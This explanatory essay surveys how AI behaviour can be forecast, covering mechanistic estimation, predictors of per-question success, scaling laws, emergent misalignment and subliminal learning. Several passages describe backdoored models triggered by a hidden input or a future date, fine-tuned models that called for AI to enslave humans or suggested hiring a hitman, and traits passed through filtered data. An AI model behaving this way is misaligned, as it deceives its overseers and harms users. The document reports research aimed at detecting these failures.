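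The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that it output only whether a value exceeded a high threshold. Their algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling that many runs would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, excluding some redundant ones that the current program performs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised it for real hardware. The slower running time doesn't affect the theorem.

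So a system can consist of random numbers, with no describable design, and its average can still take less computation to calculate than to estimate by sampling. Wolfram inferred from the messy mechanisms of his rule arrays that no shortcut exists, and this result counts against that kind of inference. It doesn't contradict irreducibility for single runs, because the algorithm can't give the output for any particular input faster than the network does. Wu and colleagues suggest the average behaviour of cellular automata as another test of their approach. They accept that the general conjecture is bold, since it would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

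### From random weights to trained ones

The algorithm is more accurate on wider networks and less accurate on deeper ones. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by up to eight when K is 3, whereas sampling is no less accurate on deep networks. The researchers don't know how to match sampling on very deep networks, or on narrow ones when the required precision is high. ARC has since started a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

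Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, are also an open problem. ARC expects them to be much harder than MLPs because the repetition can produce complicated structure even from random weights. A chatbot also reuses its weights for every token it writes, and an agent does so over thousands of steps.

The biggest gap is that the method doesn't yet work for trained networks. It starts from bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them, but training can make a specific complicated departure important. For example, suppose units A and B are each +1 or −1 at random and C is their product. Every pair is independent, so all the covariances are zero. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances would put the chance that all three are +1 at 1/8, as if they were independent. The true chance is 1/4, because C must be +1 whenever A and B are. Tracking every relation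 among up to, say, ten units would take far too much computation, so the estimator needs a way to select the few to track.

ARC hopes to supply this knowledge as "advice" that a second program updates at each step of training. In one version of the matching sampling principle, the second program may take only about as long as the training. The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw.

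Cryptography gives a reason to watch a network's training instead of analysing its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its outputs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* shows that, under this assumption, nobody with feasible computing power could distinguish a scrambled circuit that always outputs 1 from one that outputs 0 on a single hidden input. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, an explanation of its behaviour would still exist, but finding it would be infeasible. A predictor who had watched the training might already have that explanation, just as someone who knows a pseudorandom generator's seed can predict its output.

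There is no evidence yet that ordinary training produces anything like a scrambled program, and little evidence that ARC's advice can work. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last set of weights. In his June 2026 essay, ARC's Winer wrote that the group didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the weights soon stopped being random. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reported that, on small language models, methods that used a model's internals beat plain sampling but lost to methods that searched for suitable inputs.

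### Objections to the programme

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical. One of his objections is that much of what a model learns is empirical regularity. A language model may predict a certain surname after a certain first name because the two appear together in its training text, and no analysis of the computation can derive that fact from anything deeper. In an explanation of limited length, we have to take some such facts as given. But if we also take "the model behaves well" as given, we will miss a mechanism that produces good behaviour only under test conditions.

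According to Matolcsi, ARC plans to avoid drawing a sharp line. It would score each behaviour by how important it is to explain, and use a search with a fixed computing budget to build up the explanation piece by piece. He replies that dividing the budget sensibly is crucial to explaining anything interesting, but that it seems extremely hard and nobody knows how to do it.

A 2026 response from ARC's side, in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that purely computational systems now form a clean subproblem. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself and used no data about the world. If ARC can't explain a system like that, it can't blame empirical regularities. This makes ARC's research programme easier to test, but the objection still stands for models that learn from human text.

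Nobody can "derive" the distribution of real inputs from first principles either, including how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. Winer proposes learning this distribution from samples and using mechanistic analysis only for the model. He argues that training has optimised the model to look good to people, but nothing has optimised nature to fool them. This argument is weaker for agents, because other AI systems now write many of the pages and messages that agents read. Samples can still show how common each kind of input is, but they are likely to miss a rare input that another system has designed to cause a failure.

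An accurate average may also fail to reveal a dangerous model. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A random guess at a 1,024-bit factor has about a 10^−308 chance of being right, so even a perfect estimate of the model's rate of misbehaviour on ordinary inputs would be practically zero.

ARC wants to handle such cases by changing the distribution of inputs used for the average. People can describe the set of inputs that contain a correct factorisation even though they can't produce one, and an estimator that works from the system's structure might be able to use that description. No such estimator exists, and even with one, someone would have to think of the trigger before they could describe the inputs that contain it.

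For less unusual triggers, Hilton suggests considering a wide range of inputs. His example is a model that behaves well until it is convinced that the year is 2032. Testers can't write news reports that would fool it, because they don't know what will happen by then. But they could randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that some combination would be convincing. The estimator would only need to detect from the weights that several internal checks could all succeed together and set off the bad behaviour, without finding the combination that does this.

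## How well can success and failure be forecast case by case?

Even an exact average score doesn't show which of a model's answers to trust. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, solves 79.8% of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this figure doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, because it is the same for the easiest problem and the hardest.

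The usual way to forecast individual results is to run a model on thousands of questions, record which ones it gets right, and train a small program to predict the result from the question. The program can then score a new question before the model answers it, and the user can send doubtful cases to a person or a different model.

### How to score a predictor

Calibration measures how closely a predictor's probabilities match the model's actual success rate. If a well-calibrated predictor gives each of 1,000 questions an 80% chance of success, the model should get about 800 of them right. A predictor that gives every question the model's average success rate is well calibrated but useless for forecasting individual cases, because it doesn't show which questions the model is more likely to get right.

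Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. An AUROC of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of forecasts are right. The AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if every probability is halved.

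Someone with a safety requirement also needs to know how many questions the model can safely take on. If the tolerable error rate is 5%, the predictor accepts as many of the highest-scoring questions as it can while keeping the model's error rate on them at or below 5%. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) calls the accepted share of questions the predictably valid region.

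The share of questions that a predictor accepts can shrink very quickly as the tolerated error rate among accepted answers falls. For a model that is right 75% of the time, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.7 could accept about 82% of questions at a tolerance of 20%, 24% at 10%, and only 3% at 5%. These figures assume that the scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width.

### Predicting from the text of a question

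The PredictaBoard benchmark scores a model and a predictor of its mistakes as a pair. Scoring the predictor alone would favour bad models, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable, and scoring only the model would ignore whether anyone can foresee its mistakes. In one of the paper's illustrations, a system that is right half the time beats one that is right 66% of the time, because the first system's failures are much easier to foresee.

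Pacchiardi and colleagues collected the results of 41 models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They turned the text of each question into a list of numbers in four ways and trained three standard types of classifier on each version, which gave 12 predictors per model and 492 pairs of model and predictor. Predictors are not allowed to use the model's answer, partly because running the model is wasteful when it will predictably fail.

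Most of the pairs did about as well as guessing, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. At a tolerance of 20%, the best pairs could accept many questions, which isn't surprising since the best model was already right 75% of the time. The share of questions accepted dropped sharply at 10%, and was close to zero for every predictor at tolerances stricter than 5%. Predictors trained on MMLU-Pro did even worse on a separate set of reasoning puzzles.

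They also looked at the largest mistakes of the best pair at the 20% tolerance, which included a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The five wrong answers that the predictor had rated most likely to be correct were mostly to short questions that looked straightforward. The five correct answers that it had rated least likely to be correct were to very long questions, many of them about law or engineering. Ten questions are too few to support a general claim, but they suggest that the predictor relied on cues, such as length, that only partly track how hard a question is for the model.

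### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues got better results by rating each question on the abilities it requires. Their 18 scales run from 0 to "5 or more" and cover demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the amount of work involved. A 19th rating records how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with those of a panel of five people. For each of 15 language models, the researchers then trained a classifier to predict success from the 19 ratings alone.

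They compared this with two predictors that used the text directly. One used lists of numbers that represent the words in the question, and the other was a language model with 8 billion weights that they had trained for the purpose. These are the average AUROCs, with more weight on the more accurate models:

| Questions used for testing | Demand ratings | Word-based predictor | Trained language model |
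|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the language model did as well as the demand ratings, but it took 300 hours to train on a specialised chip, while the classifier using the ratings took four seconds on a laptop. The ratings were clearly better on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the word-based predictor did slightly worse than guessing. Calibration was also good, with an average gap between predicted and actual success rates of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

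Converting an AUROC into a share of correct forecasts requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If we again assume two bell curves of equal width, the demand-based predictor would be right about 83% of the time for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. Always predicting success would be right 71% of the time, which is GPT-4o's success rate. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the figures are 87% and 84% respectively. On new benchmarks, the predictor's accuracy falls to about 79% for GPT-4o, and for o1 it is no better than always predicting success.

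The forecasts can still help choose which questions to trust a model to answer. On the same assumption, the predictor for GPT-4o could accept about 45% of familiar questions and about 28% of questions from new benchmarks at a tolerance of 5%.

It isn't fair to compare these results with PredictaBoard's, which look much worse, because successes are easier to tell from failures in a collection that mixes very easy and very hard questions than within a single exam. The later version in *Nature*, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), gives the example of a small DeepSeek model that gets 90.5% right on a set of primary-school maths problems and 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems. Anyone who knew only which set a question came from could forecast fairly well whether the model would get it right.

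Some of the predictive power also comes from the form of the test. A predictor that used only three ratings (how unusual a question is, how much work it involves and how hard the answer is to guess) had an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. Those ratings reflected, for example, whether a question was multiple-choice, but not whether it needed logic or chemistry.

### Predicting from inside the model

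A predictor with access to a model's internal activity can use that as well as the question. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, recorded a model's internal activity after it had read a question but before it began to answer. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the recorded values, to predict whether the answer would be right.

One of the models tested was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It answered each maths problem five times, and its most common answer was counted. With little reasoning, it was right on 86.6% of problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for a predictor based on word frequencies. The probe's AUROC was lower when the model reasoned for longer.

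Even imperfect forecasts saved money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each problem to a model that was likely to solve it cheaply. On one set of maths problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. A wrong forecast slightly reduces accuracy or wastes a little computing time, so this use can tolerate more errors than a safety case could.

Asking the model to predict its own success works less well. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. From one Claude model to the next, overconfidence tended to decrease and the ability to tell which tasks the model would solve tended to improve, but the other two families showed no such trend.

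All the models in these prediction studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well anyone can forecast when the strongest models of 2026 will succeed. Those newer models fail on fewer of the same questions.

### Human forecasters

People have generally done badly at forecasting whether an AI system will succeed at a particular task. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, published an online quiz in which visitors forecast whether GPT-4 would succeed at various tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that the participants did only slightly better than random guessing.

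Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied the reason in the same year. They collected about 19,000 examples of how people revise their expectations of someone's ability on one question after seeing how they did on another. These inferences follow consistent patterns and work fairly well when applied to other people. If a colleague can solve a difficult calculus problem, we can safely assume that they can add. Language models don't have the same pattern of strengths, so people overestimated them after seeing a good answer. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their good answers had made people overconfident in them.

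*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper also led by Lexin Zhou, tested whether models make errors only on hard tasks, as is commonly assumed. Across several families of models up to GPT-4, the models did better on questions that people found easy, but they made errors even on the easiest ones. The larger, more heavily trained models declined fewer questions and instead gave plausible wrong answers, many of which human checkers missed.

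Those models are now several generations old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on simple tasks. Newer evidence suggests that how hard people find a task is still a limited guide to whether a model will fail it. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was consistently better than these scores at predicting which problems the model would fail. The two measures also agreed less as the model reasoned for longer and solved more of the problems that students find hard. This evidence is indirect, because nobody asked people to forecast the model's results.

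### Does the wording matter?

If a slight change in wording can alter the answer, a forecaster needs to know the user's exact words, not just the gist of the question. Earlier studies found that formatting alone could change a model's accuracy on a single task by up to 76 percentage points.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested this on 100 primary-school maths problems. An AI system rewrote each problem in many ways, and automatic checks removed faulty versions, leaving 4,473. Six kinds of change kept the right answer the same, at severities from 1 to 5. A seventh made the problem impossible to answer, so that the right response was to point this out. Golsefid counted a model as having collapsed when its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the original problems. The table shows the lowest level at which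 this happened:

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | never | never | never | never |
| Spelling mistakes and noise | never | never | never | 2 |
| Different formatting | never | never | never | never |
| Irrelevant sentences | never | never | 1 | never |
| Padding | never | never | 3 | never |
| Contradictory instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
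| Unanswerable problem | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed accurate under every change that only altered the wording or added harmless text. For example, o4-mini scored 96.5% on paraphrased problems and 98% on the originals. (The 96.5% gives more weight to versions that differ more from the original.) For these models and problems, exact wording is a minor source of unpredictability. Accuracy collapsed for all four models when the text included commands to ignore the task or do the wrong calculation, though for the stronger two this happened only at the highest level.

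For unanswerable problems, the levels are different types of flaw. The models flagged missing information more than 90% of the time, but three of the four flagged an impossible premise only 7% or 8% of the time. They did the arithmetic and returned a number instead. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, flagged 47% of the impossible premises. The instruction to give a final number may have encouraged the models to give one, although they still flagged missing information. GPT-4o mini also graded these responses, and Golsefid didn't check its grades against human ones.

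A collapse like this makes a model less reliable, but not harder to predict. Someone who knows about the weakness and can recognise an impossible premise could forecast failure on every such question and be right more than nine times in ten for three of these models. Failure is harder to forecast when a model fails on a third of similar-looking questions and nobody knows how those questions differ from the rest.

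None of the four is a current frontier model, and primary-school maths is a narrow test. Small changes in wording may matter more on tasks near the limit of a model's ability.

### Errors that models share

Language models often make mistakes on the same inputs. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time.

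Errors were more alike among models from the same company or with the same architecture. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. Overlapping training data is one plausible reason. Mistakes in the answer key are another, because good models will all be marked wrong for the same correct answers.

When one model fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, sometimes with the same wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier work in which a small language model, trained on a larger model's results, rejected nearly half of the inputs that the larger model would have failed on, before the larger model ran. Shared errors also make it risky to use one model to check another's answers, because the checker is likely to accept mistakes that it would have made itself.

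### Where the remaining errors come from

Zhou and colleagues list several reasons why their forecasts aren't perfect, including lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, test questions that a model has memorised, sensitivity to wording, and randomness in how models produce answers. The automatic graders and raters also made some mistakes, so the true AUROCs may be a little higher than the measured ones.

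They class lucky guesses and memorisation as irreducible uncertainty, but neither has to be random. A developer might be able to look up whether a question was in the training data, and a model that always picks its most probable next word will make the same lucky guess every time. In both cases, a predictor given only the question is missing information.

Randomness in a model's output explains only part of the gap. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran two small maths models 50 times on each competition problem and trained probes to predict the share of successes. Over 50 runs, most of the randomness averages out, and chance typically shifts that share by no more than about seven percentage points. Yet the probes' ranking of the problems correlated with the actual ranking at only 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of what the probes missed must therefore have come from consistent differences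 in how each model handled each problem.

Outsiders lack information about that feature. Someone with the model's weights could find it by running the model 50 times on the problem and checking the answers, which is feasible but not a shortcut. None of these studies tested whether a method that uses less computation could also find it, so they don't show that the remaining cases are computationally hard to predict.

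Checking the answers may be the harder part. Software tests can check many programming answers automatically, and competition problems come with solutions. When a user brings a problem that nobody has solved, running the model shows what it will answer but not whether the answer is right. Forecasting success then depends on how hard the answer is to check, as well as on the model.

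## Can developers foresee what a new model will do?

A developer can run a finished model to see what it does, but a planned model has no weights to examine or outputs to sample. Developers want a forecast before they pay for a large training run, which can take months, so they have to base it on the planned data and design and the results of smaller models.

### Scaling laws

The most reliable forecasts at this stage are of a model's loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

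In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation, data and weights. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and E is a floor that more computation can't lower. The floor is above zero because no model can predict every word of an unfamiliar text. Researchers find E, a and b by fitting the curve to small runs.

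Suppose runs of 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 operations end with losses of 2.700, 2.494 and 2.331. The loss drops by 0.206 and then by 0.163, so the second drop is about 0.79 times the first. If this ratio holds for each further tenfold increase in operations, the floor is about 1.7, b is 0.1, and a run of 10^24 operations will end with a loss of about 2.10. The three small runs together take about 1% of the computation of the large one.

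OpenAI used this method for GPT-4 before the model had finished training. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI accurately forecast the final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, from runs that used at most a thousandth of that computation. That forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

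Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. In the example, the big run raises the typical probability of the right token from about 10% to 12%, but nobody can tell from that whether the model will write working programs. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that loss had improved smoothly across the GPT-3 family, while accuracy at adding three-digit numbers stayed below 1% for models with under 6 billion weights, then reached 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

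### Are sudden abilities an effect of measurement?

Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates the jumps. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, all-or-nothing scores rise sharply while the token probabilities behind them improve smoothly. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others. It then gets a 50-token answer completely right with probability q^50:

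| Accuracy per token | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 0.001% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 22% | 60% |

On a test with 100 questions, a model with 0.90 accuracy per token would probably score zero. A later model with 0.99 accuracy would seem to have gained the ability suddenly.

The jump still matters to users, who need the whole answer, but someone who had measured accuracy per token in small models could have predicted it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general version, in which an underlying score z = a log s + b grows smoothly with scale s and a benchmark records only whether z exceeds a threshold τ. The result then jumps from 0 to 1 where log s = (τ − b)/a, and anyone who can measure z in small models can calculate that point. Real forecasts will be rougher than q^50 suggests because mistakes aren't independent. An error early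 in a calculation usually spoils the later steps.

Some jumps remain even under a smoother metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues measured performance on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and a squared-error score. All three began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain threshold. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025).

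Knowing the loss threshold would make forecasting easier, since developers can forecast loss. But if every existing model's loss is still above the threshold, their scores on that test don't show where it is, however carefully the forecaster fits them.

Chance can also affect whether a model acquires an ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, notes that some jumps persist as two-peaked results across random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Some runs acquire the ability and others of the same size don't. In such cases, a forecast made without the seed can at best give the probability that a run will acquire the ability.

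### How many scores follow a trend?

The dispute about particular jumps does not settle how common they are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether the score on each of 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18, or 39%, did. On the others, scores either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

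The trend also depended on details of the set-up. Scores on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other changes. The text used to measure loss mattered too. On one reading test, models trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed to improve faster than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on web text, but slower when they measured it on computer code.

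The 39% comes from one project's models and tasks, and Lourie and colleagues stress that better methods may raise it. "Irregular" results can also still be predictable. A score that falls steadily is as easy to extrapolate as one that rises, provided the trend continues. It doesn't always continue. On a task about judging whether a past bet had been wise, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

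Training after pretraining adds more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that task accuracy often follows a power law in computation when researchers hold the rest of the set-up fixed, but that models with similar pretraining computation perform very differently after further training. The paper therefore forecasts the upper limit of what models reach at a given level of computation instead of each model's score.

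Once a training run has started, its early results can help developers predict the rest. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and showed forecasters the first 20% of each, along with its settings, description and code. On their skill score, repeating the last observed value earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 1. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best program that only fits curves scored 0.62. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts, the figures were 0.43 and 0.13. None of the methods reliably predicted which runs would fail.

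Zhao and colleagues also varied the information and tools available to the forecasters. Adding related past runs to the prompt cut the error in loss-curve forecasts by 39%, while a programming sandbox and a literature search added little. These forecasts seem to be limited mainly by a lack of information.

Sometimes the information needed to predict a new ability is inside the network. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined Pythia, a family of small open models with copies saved throughout training. After about 2.1 billion tokens of training, the models suddenly learned to continue a random sequence they had already seen once. This ability depends on a component that finds the earlier occurrence, which in turn depends on a simpler component that tracks the previous token. The simpler component strengthened one saved copy earlier than the ability appeared, so someone monitoring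 it would have had a warning that they couldn't have got from test scores. But they would have needed to know which component to monitor, and researchers identified the mechanism by studying models that already had the ability.

### Emergent misalignment

The forecasts above are all of quantities that someone chose to measure, but training can also change behaviour that nobody was measuring. Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

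The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as Betley and colleagues expected. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

To measure it, they asked the models each of eight open-ended questions many times, had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 100 for harm and for coherence, and discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original model never did. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50%.

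Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on the same kind of requests answered with secure code didn't produce the effect. Neither did training on the insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, not just their content.

Other training data gave very different rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 27% to 35% for models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports 5.9% after training on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, neither of which is malicious. The rates aren't strictly comparable because they come from different models and questions, and none estimates how often a model would misbehave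 in ordinary use.

Before publishing, the team described the experiment to a few researchers without revealing the result and asked them to predict it. Owain Evans, who led the work, told 80,000 Hours in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that people did not expect the result, though he called the exercise "a little survey". The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* adds that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour.

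Experiments on smaller models might not have helped at first. Fine-tuning on insecure code had almost no such effect on GPT-4o mini and little on GPT-3.5, so extrapolating from them would have suggested that GPT-4o was safe to fine-tune. But the data explained part of the difference. Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand what makes the insecure code malicious. For *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues wrote new sets of bad advice that made small models misaligned 40% of the time, compared with 6% before, and they found the effect even in a model with half a billion weights. As with exact-match scores, an effect that had seemed to need a large model was visible in small ones once researchers used a better test.

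### Subliminal learning

Fine-tuning can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed any numbers with suspicious associations and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model then also preferred owls, about 60% of the time according to an interviewer at 80,000 Hours. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

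The preference passes from teacher to student mainly when both start from the same model. A Llama student, for example, didn't pick it up from a GPT teacher's numbers. Evans takes this as evidence that the numbers contain no hidden meaning, because models from different companies learn from similar text and should both recognise such a meaning.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the student has the starting weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change u. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Ju. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJu, where η is a small positive number. The part of this step along u is proportional to uᵀJᵀJu = |Ju|², which is never negative.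 If u was a training step towards liking owls, the student's step also makes it like owls slightly more, unless Ju is zero.

The result holds whatever the prompts are about, so developers can't rely on filtering the numbers for meaning to prevent it. The argument fails if the student has different starting weights, because J is then a different matrix. The calculation also covers only small steps and doesn't show how strong the preference will become, which a forecaster would need the weights to predict.

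### Forecasting side effects before fine-tuning

After these discoveries, researchers looked for warning signs. OpenAI reported in 2025 that one internal feature, a pattern of activity it named a "toxic persona", largely controls emergent misalignment. According to Betley and colleagues, training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then becomes active on unrelated requests. OpenAI could use the feature to predict whether a fine-tuned model would misbehave. Because this requires the fine-tuned model, the prediction can replace some testing but comes too late to stop the training.

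Anthropic and outside collaborators published a method in the same year that can give an earlier warning, called persona vectors. To find the vector for a trait such as flattery, researchers record a model's internal activity on answers that show the trait and on answers that don't, and take the average difference. Before any fine-tuning, they can then check how far a set of training examples would push the model in that direction. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards.

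In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on a larger scale. They fine-tuned four models, each time towards one of 49 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They then measured how each model's adherence to 66 values changed. If two values have similar internal representations in the original model, training on one should strengthen the other. The correlation between similarity and the measured effect was 0.45 for the best methods based on internal activity, but only 0.05 for a method that compared written descriptions of the values.

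No such similarity measure could have reached a correlation above 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness differently from how training on kindness affects honesty. The internal methods therefore found a real signal but missed much of what a similarity measure could have captured.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on particular data will significantly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. The questions cover 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Leading language models did badly when simply asked for a forecast. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, had an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than guessing.

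Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the task. One AI system searched the training data for harmful patterns, and another rated how coherently and how broadly those patterns pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often that kind of misbehaviour had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model already showed it. The formula's predictions reached an AUROC of 0.80 on new data and on models stronger than any used to fit it.

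The gain is useful but modest. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases. Always forecasting a 22% chance would give a mean squared error of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the new method. Misbehaviour was also measured with multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the ratings to remove suspicious examples from real training data, models usually improved on those questions, but a test with open conversations showed little benefit.

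### Were the surprises computationally hard to foresee?

Much of the evidence suggests that forecasters lacked knowledge. Fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples takes far less compute than pretraining it, so researchers could easily have run the experiment that reveals emergent misalignment before 2025. As far as anyone knows, nobody had thought to do it. Since then, forecasts have improved because researchers looked at models' internal activity and at the results of similar experiments. For subliminal learning, researchers can predict the direction of the effect with a few lines of algebra.

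The first objection to this reading is that it relies on hindsight. Researchers identified the toxic persona feature after they knew that insecure code caused broad misalignment. A persona vector exists only for a trait that someone has thought to specify, and the benchmarks cover only the 16 kinds of misbehaviour or 66 values that people listed beforehand. Before 2025, a developer would have had to pick the right side effect to test for from an enormous number of possibilities. These tools let developers check one suspicion with little effort, but that doesn't show that anyone could have easily found the right one.

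Knowing about the phenomenon in general also hasn't been enough to predict it. Opus 4.6 came out about a year after the first paper on emergent misalignment and had probably seen descriptions of it in training, yet it forecast poorly from the data. Evans's team still can't explain some of its own results. Training on 200 outdated bird names made some models, but not others, answer as if they were living in the 19th century.

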